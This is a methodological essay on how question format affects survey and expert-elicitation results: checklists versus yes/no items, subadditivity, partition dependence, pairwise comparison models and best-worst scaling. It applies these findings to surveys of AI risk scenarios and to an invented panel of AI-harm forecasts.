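Answering yes or no to each item is the simplest kind of independent rating, with a scale of only two points. The usual alternative, a checklist, is not quite forced choice, because people can tick more than one box. But they can stop reading a checklist after ticking a few boxes, whereas in the yes/no format they are asked to answer every item.

At Washington State University, students marked more options with yes/no questions than with a checklist in all 16 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 15. Smyth and colleagues found that students who spent more than the average time on a checklist marked a mean of 5.6 options, while quicker students marked 3.7. With yes/no questions, time made little difference (5.2 and 5.0). The quick checklist users also favored options near the top of the list in eight of ten comparisons. Satisficing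 explains these results well.

A second explanation is yes-saying, the tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes, which would make the yes/no figures too high instead of the checklist figures too low. To test this, Smyth and colleagues added a "don't know" or "neutral" answer to two of the questions. If undecided students had been saying yes to be agreeable, the new option should have drawn answers away from "yes". It did not, and in one question it drew them mostly from "no".

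In a 2018 Pew Research Center experiment, yes/no questions and a checklist gave the same order for six events that had happened to respondents personally, even though 52% reported being overcharged by a mechanic or repairman in the yes/no format and only 36% did on the checklist. In the list that also covered family members, two neighboring items changed places. Bankruptcy had 27% and addiction treatment 28% on the checklist, compared with 37% and 32% in the yes/no format. The Center concluded that either format will do if only the order matters. It asked about unpleasant experiences to guard against yes-saying, but it did not check the answers against records.

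An earlier experiment by the Center suggests that rule does not hold everywhere. In 2017, the Center asked 4,867 adults which personal traits described them well. "Honor and duty are my core values" got 78% in the yes/no format and 44% on the checklist, and it moved from second place to fourth. The Center says the reason is unclear but notes that answers about vague attitudes are more sensitive to format than answers about concrete events. Yes-saying is one plausible cause, because answering "no" to honor and duty feels more like admitting a fault than leaving a box unchecked does.

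The most recent large test is *Endorsement of Select All versus Forced Choice Response Options* (Kaplan, Yu and Williams, 2025), a presentation from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. It randomly assigned 1,008 people in an online panel to answer with a checklist or with a yes or no for each item. Again, people agreed with more items in the yes/no format on all four topics, but the size of the difference varied.

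| Topic | Extra agreement in the yes/no format |
|---|---|
| Mobile apps used in the past year | 3.2 points |
| Appliances included with the home | 7.7 points |
| Steps taken when last looking for work | 10.6 points |
| Opinions about surveys | 15.0 points |

The difference was largest for opinions. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know the true values, so they cannot say which format was more accurate. They recommend yes/no answers for short attitude surveys and checklists for behavior that few people are likely to report, where the yes/no format would take longer for little gain.

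Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008) found that students gave nearly the same number of yes answers by telephone and online, 5.54 and 5.50 per question. But the layout of the questions matters. *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items* reports no difference between checklist and yes/no when both appear as grids, and higher yes/no figures only when each item was a separate question. This suggests some of the usual gap comes from showing items one at a time, which a researcher can do in any format.

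### When the order is likely to change

In these experiments, changing the format usually preserved the order of the items but often changed the levels, gaps and correlations. The order is most stable when the items are far apart. In 1980, honesty in a child was so far ahead of everything else that any reasonable format would have shown it. The order is less stable in the middle of a list, where a small format effect is enough to swap two neighbors, and with vague items, where the effect can be large.

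The number of picks also matters. People who ranked in 1980 named three favorites and three least important qualities, so a quality that was everyone's second choice still got credit. Each member of the invented panel named only one danger, which is why AI-run AI research lost its lead. The close agreement in the 1980 survey is therefore evidence about rankings that include more than a first choice, and only weak evidence about surveys that ask each expert for a single top risk.

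Almost all participants in these experiments were members of the public or students, and most judged values, opinions or their own experiences. Two results from 1980 bear on whether experts would behave differently. The variance of college graduates' ratings was about twice that of people who had not finished high school. But parents, who had presumably thought more about what matters in a child, did not distinguish between the qualities more than people without children did, and on one measure they distinguished less. AI specialists are highly educated, so they may give fewer identical ratings than the public, but their knowledge of AI does not guarantee this.

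A randomized comparison is harder with an expert panel than with the public, because panels are small. If a researcher split 272 experts evenly between two formats, the standard error of the difference would be roughly 6 percentage points for an item that about 40% endorse. A gap of 8 points, the average in Pew Research Center's 2018 experiment, could easily go unnoticed on any single item. Asking every expert in both formats some months apart, as Moors and colleagues did in the Netherlands, would make better use of a small panel, although some experts might change their minds about AI in the meantime.

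## Do judged probabilities depend on how the possibilities are listed?

People give different percentages when a researcher describes the same possibilities differently, even though a percentage has a fixed meaning and a point on a five-point importance scale does not. The kind of error depends on how the researcher asks. When people judge mutually exclusive possibilities one at a time, their probabilities tend to add up to more than 100%. Asking them to divide 100% over a list fixes the total, but they tend to spread it too evenly, so an item's probability depends on how many others are on the list.

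Neither error is visible unless the probabilities should add up to a known total. The invented specialist could give four AI harms a total of 140% because more than one of them could happen. But if the question is which capability will cause the first major harm, with "none by 2035" as a fifth option, exactly one option will turn out to be right, so the five probabilities should total 100%.

### One event at a time

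The psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description H has a level of support, s(H), which is how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability that H is true, and not its alternative A, is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

If cyberattack has a support of 3 and "anything else" has a support of 2, the specialist gives cyberattack 3/5, or 60%.

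The theory also assumes that a vague description of an event usually gets less support than a detailed description of the same event. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) give the example of homicide in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*. "Homicide by an acquaintance or homicide by a stranger" covers the same deaths as "homicide", but the longer description may remind people of cases they had overlooked or make those cases more vivid. If people judge the two kinds separately, the combined support is at least as high as for the longer description.

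"Anything else" is a very vague description, so people might give it too little support. Suppose four possibilities each have a support of 1. The three alternatives to any one of them should then have a combined support of 3, but a person who lumps them together might give them only 1.5. Each possibility then gets a probability of 1 / (1 + 1.5) = 40%, and the four add up to 160%. This tendency of separately judged parts to add up to more than the whole is called subadditivity.

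Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found a very similar total among 52 physicians at Tel Aviv University. The physicians all read about the same 67-year-old man hospitalized with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes, assigned at random. Exactly one of the four outcomes had to happen.

| Outcome | Average probability |
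|---|---|
| Dies in the hospital | 14% |
| Leaves the hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from 134% to 194%, so chance is unlikely to explain why the total exceeds 100%. The formula with one constant discount fits these averages only if the physicians gave the three unnamed outcomes about 41% of the support they would have given them by name.

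Redelmeier and colleagues doubt that the physicians' estimates were too high only because the question hinted that the outcome was likely, since they had told the physicians that colleagues were judging other outcomes. They also gave the same case to 149 medical students, asking half for the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay and half for the chance that he would die. The averages were 78% and 21%, a total of 99%. If people simply inflated the probability of whatever they were asked about, this total should also have been too high. Support theory predicts 100% here because "not surviving" means "dying", so there are no other outcomes to overlook.

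Since each physician judged only one outcome, the 164% doesn't prove that any single physician was inconsistent. Koehler and colleagues tested individuals by asking 115 Stanford students and staff to judge how likely a student was to be majoring in each of four social sciences, based on one course the student had taken. The questions were mixed up so that the need for a total of 100% was not obvious. Only seven participants gave probabilities that totaled 100% or less. Course notes from the University of California, San Francisco describe a similar result for clinicians, whose probabilities for competing diagnoses of the same patient usually added up to much more than 100%.

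In the Stanford experiment, the totals were also higher when the evidence fit the majors better. They were higher for a statistics course, which fits all four majors well, than for a physics course, which fits none. Koehler and colleagues call this the enhancement effect. It may also affect forecasts about AI. If a new system makes every route to a first disaster look more plausible, experts who judge the routes separately may raise all their estimates, although for exclusive routes a higher probability for one has to be offset by lower probabilities for others or for "none".

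Totals can also be too low. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in the same experiments. They also cite earlier work with totals below 100% even when there were only two possibilities, which support theory rules out. More recently, in Ding and Feldman's *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, one group estimated the chance that IBM would have the day's biggest gain among 30 large stocks, and also the chance that it would not. The estimates averaged 18% and 76%, for a total of 94%. Perhaps people who know little about a question hesitate to give either side a high number. Subadditivity is common when there are three or more possibilities, but researchers can't assume that separate estimates will always total more than 100%.

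### Dividing 100% over a list

Requiring people's answers to add up to 100% removes the inconsistency but not the influence of the description. Redelmeier and colleagues also asked 59 hospital doctors at Stanford to read about a young woman with abdominal pain and divide 100% among possible diagnoses. Half had a short list with gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half's list also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

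All possibilities other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy together got 50% on the short list and 69% on the long one. Gastroenteritis averaged 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one, so its judged probability fell by about half because of the other possibilities listed. Each group's answers totaled 100%, so a reader who saw only one group's numbers would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

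Engineers had met the same problem in fault trees, diagrams that divide a failure into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested trees of four to eight branches for a car that fails to start. In one version, experienced mechanics imagined 100 such cars and divided them among branches such as the battery, the ignition and "all other problems". Some saw a tree with several branches missing. They should have counted the cars with those causes under "all other problems", but both mechanics and college students were quite insensitive to the omissions. Splitting one branch into two also made that cause seem more important.

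Later studies examined why people assign too little probability to "all other problems". *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested whether people fail to think of the missing causes, are unsure what the category includes, or assume that a tree drawn by experts must be nearly complete. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't fully adjust for the missing branches.

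Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed a more general explanation. They suggested that people given a list of possibilities start by assigning each an equal probability, then adjust toward what they believe, but not far enough. They call the result partition dependence, because the starting point depends on how the researcher divides the possibilities into categories.

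Fox and Clemen reported five studies. Two showed the effect for separate events and for quantities divided into ranges. Two more showed that it shrinks as people know more about the subject. In the fifth, leading experts in decision analysis, the field that designs such questions, still showed it. They also found that the explanations from the fault-tree research could not fully account for it.

Those results suggest that knowing the subject protects people better than knowing about probability does. AI specialists know their subject, but few can know much about the relative chances of disasters that have never happened, so we can't be sure how much their knowledge protects them.

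### A simple model

The pull toward equal shares fits in one line of algebra. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* treats a judged probability as a weighted mix of the support for an event and an equal share for every category. In a simplified form,

p = w × belief + (1 − w) / n

Here *n* is the number of categories and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives to their own belief. With w = 1 the list has no effect, and with w = 0 every category gets the same probability. The table uses w = 0.7 and shows the answers of a person who believes that one event has a 5% chance and another 60%.

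| Categories on the list | Stated chance of the 5% event | Stated chance of the 60% event |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.5% | 57% |
| 5 | 9.5% | 48% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 45% |

The distortion is largest, in relative terms, for unlikely events. On the list of two, the person says 18.5% for something they consider 5% likely, and most catastrophes that people worry about are roughly that likely or less so. In the Delphi study where AI experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity, the starting point for each level, including "catastrophic", would be 20%.

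Within a single list, the model adds the same amount to every item, so the order stays the same, though the gaps shrink. But splitting a category can change the order. Suppose an expert believes the first major harm has a 30% chance of coming from cyberattack, a 35% chance of coming from biological design, and a 35% chance of being something else or not happening. With w = 0.7, the model predicts stated figures of 31% for cyberattack and 34.5% for biological design. If the list has separate entries for criminal and state cyberattack, the predicted figures are 36% for the two combined and 32% for biological design.

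When the invented panel voted for a single item, cyberattack lost its lead once it was split into two items. In a probability question, splitting a risk instead raises its total, because people give each entry some probability just for being on the list. A lobbyist who wanted a risk to look large would therefore want it listed as one item in a vote and as several in a probability question.

### A large replication

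The original evidence for partition dependence came from small samples. In 2003 Fox and Rottenstreich reported that changing the wording of a question could produce it without a list of possibilities. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, yes or no, and a starting point of 50%. Asking for the chance that the hottest day next week will be Sunday suggests seven possibilities and a starting point of 14%.

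Ding and Feldman repeated four of the studies with 603 American adults, after publishing their plan. They randomly assigned each person to the yes-or-no wording or to the wording that suggests a list. The effect size in the table, Cohen's d, is the difference between the two groups' averages in standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally considered small. The figures in parentheses are the original effects, which Ding and Feldman had to reconstruct from brief reports. The first three questions share a single original figure.

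| Event | Equal share: yes/no vs. list | Average answer: yes/no vs. list | Effect size (original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day next week | 50% vs. 14% | 32% vs. 27% | 0.25 (0.55) |
| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse league | 50% vs. 14% | 28% vs. 25% | 0.15 (0.55) |
| IBM gains the most of 30 stocks | 50% vs. 3% | 20% vs. 18% | 0.08 (0.55) |
| The hottest day falls on a weekday | 50% vs. 71% | 57% vs. 67% | 0.48 (0.87) |
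| A certain applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 people | 50% vs. 10% | 60% vs. 48% | 0.40 (0.47) |

The two weather questions and the job question showed clear effects. The weekday question matters most, because its list suggests a higher starting point than yes or no does, and the answers were higher. So the effect isn't just one wording making people cautious. The lacrosse result was borderline, since one statistical test supported it and another did not. The IBM question showed no reliable effect.

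In the remaining study, people chose between a sure $10 and a bet that paid $50 if IBM's stock rose the most, instead of estimating a probability. In 2003, 23% took the bet with the yes-or-no wording and 11% with the list wording. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%, so the effect did not appear. The original experiment paid some participants according to their choices and the replication didn't, which might explain the different results, but the original result was also only just significant.

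Ding and Feldman concluded that the replication was mostly successful. Espinosa (2025) agreed in the editor's recommendation after peer review, *Understanding probability assessments with partitioned framing*, but noted that the effects were weaker. Most were about a quarter to somewhat over half of their original size, and only the effect for the job question came close to its original size.

The replication also provides a rough estimate of *w*. In the model, the gap between two groups' answers should be (1 − *w*) times the gap between their starting points. On the job question, the answers differed by 12 points and the starting points by 40, so 1 − *w* is about 0.3 and *w* is about 0.7, the value in the example above. For the other questions, *w* ranges from about 0.5 (weekday) to 0.96 (IBM), and the average over all five is about 0.8.

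These people only read a wording that hinted at a list, and actual lists may have more influence. The Stanford doctors' probability for the diagnoses left out of the short list rose from 50% to 69%, which implies a w of only about 0.4. But some of that rise probably came from reminding them of appendicitis, not from a pull toward equal shares.

### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to use more than one list. If the experts who see 2 categories and those who see 10 give an event about the same probability, the list has little effect. If they don't, the difference can be used to estimate *w*. Answers of 18.5% and 6.5% differ by 12 points, while the equal shares differ by 40, so 1 − *w* is 0.3. Subtracting 0.3 times the equal share from either answer and dividing by 0.7 gives the belief of 5%. This works only if *w* is the same for both lists. It also takes many experts, since only half the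 panel answers each version. Each expert could answer both, but might remember the earlier answer. Duke University's page on Clemen lists a 2016 paper on such carryover and partition dependence in questionnaires that people fill in without an interviewer.

Most researchers add an "other" category to make the list complete, but the fault-tree studies and the study of Stanford doctors show that people give it too little probability. Hill (2012), in *Cognition in the woods*, tested whether describing what the category contains corrects this. The participants were 32 trained planners of searches for lost people, who routinely give a probability to "the rest of the world", meaning everywhere outside the search area. Planners who went through five ways in which a missing hunter could have left the area raised that probability from 19% to 22% on average. Planners who instead went through five parts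 of the search area lowered it from 16% to 14%.

The shift was small, and only 11 of the 32 showed an unpacking effect. Greater experience didn't seem to protect against it. Hill considers the bias dangerous because, in his account, long searches most often happen because the person has left the area and the planners were slow to look outside it. But no amount of detail for "other" is neutral, and a long description could make its probability too high by the same mechanism. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest describing the possibilities at a similar level of detail when comparing them, which at least avoids the worst case, where a single vivid scenario is compared with a blank.

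When separate estimates of exclusive events add up to more than 100%, analysts can divide each by the total. This is the usual form of coherence repair, which means adjusting probabilities to obey the rules of probability. The physicians' four averages become 8.5%, 16%, 33.5% and 42%, but they might have given different figures without the bias. If unnamed outcomes got 41% of their proper support, as support theory implies, undoing the discount gives 6%, 13%, 33% and 48%, so dividing by the total leaves the distribution too even.

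Rescaling also can't detect partition dependence, because when people divide 100% over a list, their answers already total 100%. And it distorts the estimates if the events are not mutually exclusive, as with the specialist's four AI harms.

Analysts can instead remove the equal share directly by reversing the model:

belief = [p − (1 − w) / n] / w

*Interior Additivity* describes a method of this general kind for quantities on a scale, and reports preliminary evidence that it reduces partition dependence. The model also shows why subtraction is useful for such quantities. Suppose an expert believes there is a 40% chance that an attack will cause less than $10 billion in damage and a 45% chance that it will cause less than $20 billion. If the expert is asked a yes-or-no question about each, the model with w = 0.7 predicts answers of 43% and 46.5%. Subtracting one from the other cancels the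 equal share, which is the same in both, and leaves 3.5% for damage between $10 billion and $20 billion. Asking about that range directly would give 18.5%, much further from the expert's belief of 5%.

Any such correction depends on *w*, which nobody knows for a given panel and which the replication suggests varies a lot from question to question. If an expert's *w* is 0.9, the expert will report a 5% belief as 6.5% on a list of five. An analyst who assumes *w* is 0.7 would correct that to 0.7%, which is further from 5% than the uncorrected answer, and would turn a reported 2% into a negative probability. Correction is therefore safest when the panel has answered with more than one list, so that the analyst can estimate *w* instead of assuming it.

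Asking for a range doesn't solve the problem either. In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, people could show that they knew very little by giving a lower and an upper probability, but their answers still depended on how the possibilities were divided.

### The 2021 survey of AI risk scenarios

A survey of AI researchers seems at first to show partition dependence. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021) wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. They asked the researchers to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss, and to say how likely each scenario on a list was to have been the cause. The list had "other" and five scenarios: a hostile superintelligence takes over; many AI systems seek influence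 and then fail catastrophically; AI systems pursue easily measured goals until people lose control; AI makes a war worse; or someone misuses AI on purpose.

The averages for the five named scenarios were all between 15% and 18%, close to the 16.7% that an equal split over six options would give, and "other" got 25%. The medians were 10% to 12.5% for the named scenarios and 20% for "other". The researchers also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, and partition dependence should be strongest when people know least.

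The individual answers don't fit that explanation. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave 70% or more, and 64% of the researchers gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Under the model, with six options and w = 0.7, nobody can answer below 5%, because even a belief of zero leaves an equal share of 0.3 / 6. But 77% of the researchers gave 5% or less to at least one scenario. If the model describes them at all, the pull toward equal shares was no stronger for most of them than in the example above.

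So the averages were nearly equal mainly because the researchers disagreed. As a benchmark, Clarke and colleagues note that if the researchers had formed six equal camps, each certain of a different option, every option would again average 16.7%, and the answers would be about 28 points from the mean on average. If everyone had split 100% equally, that distance would be zero. The actual distances were between 9 and 18 points. Removing an equal share with w = 0.7 also changes the averages little, to 14% to 19% for the named scenarios and 29% for "other". Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a blog post on the fuller results, adds that researchers leaned slightly toward scenarios from their own field, by something like 15% against 10%.

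People usually give "other" too little probability, but the figure here was high. Some researchers had specific scenarios in mind, which they described in the comments, and most of which nobody had written up publicly. If the fault-tree results carry over, listing those scenarios separately would have raised the total probability for everything now counted as "other" even further.

How the list was divided may have affected totals more than it affected single scenarios. Three of the five scenarios involve misaligned AI, meaning AI systems with goals that people did not intend, and two of those three come from a single essay, *What failure looks like*. The median researcher gave the three a combined 50%, the same share they would get from an equal split across six options. If misaligned AI had been one option out of four, the model would predict a total of about 42% with w = 0.7 and about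 45% with w = 0.8.

Two other problems make it hard to read the numbers as a clean division of 100%. The scenarios overlapped, which the survey's designers acknowledged as a limitation in a discussion on the forum LessWrong. They had also asked researchers to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, so the averages for different scenarios may come from different people. Everyone received the same list, so the survey can't show how much the list mattered. Giving half the researchers a list with the misaligned-AI scenarios merged would have tested this, although with 75 replies a shift of 5 to 8 points would have been hard to tell from noise.

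## Is it more reliable to compare two things than to score one?

On everyday questions, people usually give more consistent answers when they compare items than when they score them one at a time. An expert who compares two risks can't rate every risk near the top of a scale and doesn't have to divide 100% among a list of them. But comparisons alone don't show how likely anything is, so a panel that compares AI harms has to provide more information before anyone can read its answers as probabilities.

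### From comparisons to strengths

Each comparison yields only a winner, so analysts need a model to turn many comparisons into numbers. In Thurstone's model from 1927, every item has a typical position on a scale in a person's mind, but the position wobbles from one judgment to the next. The person picks whichever item is higher at that moment. If the wobble follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), the chance that item *i* beats item *j* is

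P(i beats j) = Φ((s_i − s_j) / σ)

Here s_i is the typical position of item *i*, σ is the amount of noise in a comparison, and Φ turns the gap between two items into a probability. With no gap, each item wins half the time. A gap of one σ gives the higher item an 84% chance of winning, and a gap of two σ gives it a 98% chance.

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler model in 1952. It gives each item a strength, w, and

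P(i beats j) = w_i / (w_i + w_j)

Under Luce's formula for a list of two items, an item with a strength of 3 beats an item with a strength of 1 three times out of four. An item's strength w is exp(v), where v is its score. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) treats the Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models as cases of one general model, in which the chance of winning depends only on the gap between the items' scores.

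The five experts on the invented panel can compare all six pairs of the four AI harms. For each pair, each expert picks the harm to which they gave the higher probability.

| | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Beats D | Total wins | Fitted strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: automated cyberattack | | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.16 |
| B: biological design | 3 | | 3 | 1 | 7 | 0.20 |
| C: mass persuasion | 3 | 2 | | 1 | 6 | 0.16 |
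| D: AI-run AI research | 3 | 4 | 4 | | 11 | 0.48 |

The fitted strengths make each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. The model gives AI-run AI research a 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.20) = 71% chance of beating biological design and a 75% chance of beating each of the other two items. Across five experts, that makes 11 expected wins, matching the table.

Cyberattack came first when the panel voted for a single item and second when researchers averaged the panel's probabilities, but it ties for last in the pairwise comparisons. Three of the five experts think it the least likely of the four harms. The other two put it far ahead of mass persuasion, but a comparison doesn't record the size of that gap. Mass persuasion beats cyberattack 3–2, but the two tie overall because cyberattack won two comparisons with AI-run AI research and mass persuasion won only one.

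Like the values in Luce's model, the strengths are relative and add up to 1 only by convention, so the 0.48 for AI-run AI research doesn't mean the panel sees a 48% chance of disaster.

The model also works poorly when everyone agrees. If every expert rates AI-run AI research one point above the other harms, that harm wins every comparison, and no finite strength fits best because a larger one always fits slightly better. To deal with this, Shah and colleagues assume a known limit on how far apart the items can be, and they show that the possible error is unbounded without one.

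### Adding events with known chances

An anchor event is an event of known frequency that researchers include among the items to place the others on a probability scale. Suppose the invented panel also compares its four harms with two events with known probabilities of 35% and 15%. All five experts judge AI-run AI research more likely than both events. Only Experts 1 and 2 judge cyberattack more likely than either. For biological design and for mass persuasion, one expert judges the harm more likely than the 35% event, and four judge it more likely than the 15% event.

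An analyst can fit strengths to all six items and then assume that the logarithm of the probability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the strength:

log p = a + b × log w

The two anchors fix *a* and *b*, and the line then gives a probability for every other item.

| | Strength without anchors | Strength with anchors | Probability from the line | Average of the experts' own estimates |
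|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-run AI research | 0.48 | 0.65 | 54% | 45% |
| Biological design | 0.20 | 0.14 | 26% | 26% |
| Mass persuasion | 0.16 | 0.12 | 24% | 24% |
| Automated cyberattack | 0.16 | 0.10 | 22% | 27% |

(The strengths with anchors are rescaled so that the four harms add up to 1, apart from rounding.)

The line recovers the panel's average for biological design and mass persuasion, even though nobody stated a probability. For AI-run AI research it gives 54%, although no expert went above 50%. That item lies above the higher anchor, so its estimate is an extrapolation. Adding the anchors to the list also changed the strengths, although no expert's opinion changed, so the model doesn't describe this panel exactly. A researcher who can't see the underlying opinions could include a third anchor and check whether the line through the other two predicts its known chance.

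The method also assumes the experts know how common the anchors are. If they think an event with a frequency of 15% happens half the time, their comparisons with it will push every other estimate down.

*Generating Human Reliability Estimates Using Expert Judgment* (Comer, Seaver and colleagues, 1984), a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, estimated how often reactor operators make particular mistakes. Nineteen certified instructors, with an average of 11 years of experience, compared pairs of tasks and then gave a direct probability for each of the 35 tasks. The researchers converted the comparisons into probabilities using two or four anchor tasks and concluded that the logarithmic relationship was the right one.

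The results depended on the choice of anchors. When the anchors came from the instructors' own direct estimates, the two methods agreed well on tasks at the level of whole reactor systems, and their estimates differed by as much as a factor of ten on only one task. Some of that agreement came from using the direct estimates to set the scale for the comparisons. Comer and colleagues also tried anchors from simulator experiments, which covered a narrow range of probabilities, and the resulting estimates differed less between tasks. AI risk has the same difficulty, since most events with known frequencies are far more common than the catastrophes researchers want to place on the scale.

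Another approach uses an expert's own estimate instead of a known frequency. De Persis, Bosque and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative system risk assessment from incomplete data with belief networks*, studied the risk that a European cargo spacecraft would explode as it re-entered the atmosphere. A belief network is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each. Engineers drew one with 11 basic causes, such as a leaking propellant valve or a short circuit in a battery. For each group of causes, an expert chose the one they felt surest about, called the cornerstone, and gave a range for its probability. The expert then judged whether each other cause was as probable as the cornerstone, or moderately, strongly, very strongly or absolutely more or less probable.

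De Persis and colleagues turned these words into weights, and the weights into ranges:

range for cause i = (w_i / w_cornerstone) × range for the cornerstone

The propellant valve had a range of 1% to 4%. The destruction of a propellant tank was moderately less probable and received half the weight, so its range was about 0.5% to 2%. If the cornerstone's range is twice as high as it should be, so is every range derived from it. A second weak point is that the researchers decided how much "moderately" should count.

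The combined chance of an explosion came to 17%. The spacecraft flew five times and never exploded on re-entry, and De Persis and colleagues report that this lowered the estimate to 10%. But recalculating from their published distributions gives about 16%, because five safe flights are little evidence against such improbable causes. Further flights would therefore correct an error in the cornerstone only slowly.

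Researchers don't need anchors if the possibilities are mutually exclusive and cover everything that could happen. Por and Budescu (2017), in *Eliciting Subjective Probabilities through Pair-wise Comparisons*, had people compare joint events, such as a sunny day together with a rise in the stock market, two at a time and say which was likelier and by how much. Since the probabilities must add up to 100%, the ratios between them determine each one. The panel's four harms don't meet this condition, because more than one of them could happen.

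### When comparing beats scoring

Scoring would be at least as informative as comparing if people compared two things by first scoring each of them. Someone who guesses that the people in two photographs are 30 and 40 years old has also said which one looks older, so a set of scores would contain every comparison and more.

Shah and colleagues compared the two methods in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each experiment had 100 participants, whom the researchers randomly assigned to either score each item or choose between two. To evaluate both groups the same way, they converted the scores into comparisons and counted a tie as half an error.

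| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
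| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of an advertising slogan | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

The last two tasks have no right answer, so their figures show how often participants disagreed with one another. Comparing did better on six of the seven tasks, though on several the advantage was small. The times are harder to interpret because the comparing group saw the same questions in pairs and so probably gave fewer answers. A single comparison may not be quicker than a single score. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), an earlier version of the work, reports an error of 46% for scored distances where the 2015 version reports 20%, so the exact size of the differences is somewhat uncertain.

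A lower error rate per answer doesn't settle which method gives better final estimates, because each comparison also carries less information. Suppose a panel gives *n* answers spread evenly over *d* items. If the answers are scores, each item gets n/d of them, and the average squared error of its estimate is

σ_c² × d / n

where σ_c is the noise in a single score. Shah and colleagues proved that with comparisons, the error of the best possible method lies between

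b_low × σ² × d / n and b_high × σ² × d / n

Here σ is the noise in a comparison, and b_low and b_high depend on that noise and on how far apart the items are, but not on *n* or *d*. Comparing is therefore better if b_high × σ² is less than σ_c², and scoring is better if b_low × σ² is greater than σ_c². A longer list or a larger panel doesn't change which method is better.

This shows that comparing is more reliable when its noise is low enough, but it gives little idea of how low that is. If the highest score on the scale equals the noise in one comparison, the bounds in the 2014 version put b_low at about 0.00002 and b_high at about 10,000. Nearly every real survey would fall between these two values. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest trying both methods on a few questions with known answers and measuring the noise.

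For three tasks, the researchers repeatedly drew five participants at random from each group and combined their answers. The comparisons gave a more accurate order on all three tasks. On city distances, the rank correlation with the true order (Kendall's tau, where 1 is a perfect match) was 0.55 for comparisons and 0.09 for scores. The comparisons also gave more accurate values for distances and piano notes, but the scores were slightly better for spelling mistakes, where the two error rates had been nearly equal. The researchers rescaled the values to a known range before checking them, but nobody knows the range for the chance of an AI disaster.

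### Best–worst scaling against ratings

Best–worst scaling yields several comparisons per question. A person who picks the highest and lowest of four items has ordered five of the six pairs, all but the middle two.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad, in *Best–Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best–worst scaling with ratings on 3,207 English words and short phrases. In one condition, 20 people rated how positive or negative each term was on a nine-point scale. In the other, people saw sets of four terms and picked the most positive and the most negative. There were twice as many sets as terms, and 10 people judged each set, so both conditions had the same total number of questions.

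Nobody knows the true positivity of a word, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad measured reliability instead. They randomly split the answers into two halves, scored the terms separately from each, and checked how well the two rankings matched. The correlation was 0.98 for best–worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The advantage of best–worst scaling was larger with fewer answers, and it needed about three questions per term to match the reliability of ten ratings. Each of those questions showed four terms, so people still looked at every term about 12 times, and the saving in mental effort is probably smaller than the saving in questions.

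Ratings did worst on complicated phrases. For 83 positive phrases that contained a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation between the two halves was 0.17 for ratings and 0.79 for best–worst scaling. When the same person rated a term twice, minutes or days apart, the two ratings differed 37% of the time. Descriptions of AI risks are much more complicated than these phrases, so the advantage of best–worst scaling might carry over to them, but the experiment didn't test this.

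Agreement between respondents, the usual check on a survey, doesn't work as a check on best-worst scaling. Mohammad and Kiritchenko point out in *Best-Worst Scaling vs. Rating Scale Annotation* that disagreement is useful information in this method. If two terms are nearly equal, people will split between them, and the terms will correctly end up with similar scores.

*Best-worst scaling improves measurement of first impressions* (Burton, Burton and colleagues, 2019) found the same advantage with photographs of faces. In one study, 95 people repeatedly picked the most and the least trustworthy of six faces, while 107 others rated each face's trustworthiness from 1 to 9. Everyone repeated their task a few days later. The average correlation between a person's first and second answers was 0.76 for best–worst scaling and 0.63 for ratings. In another study of how distinctive faces were, the correlations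 were 0.66 and 0.53.

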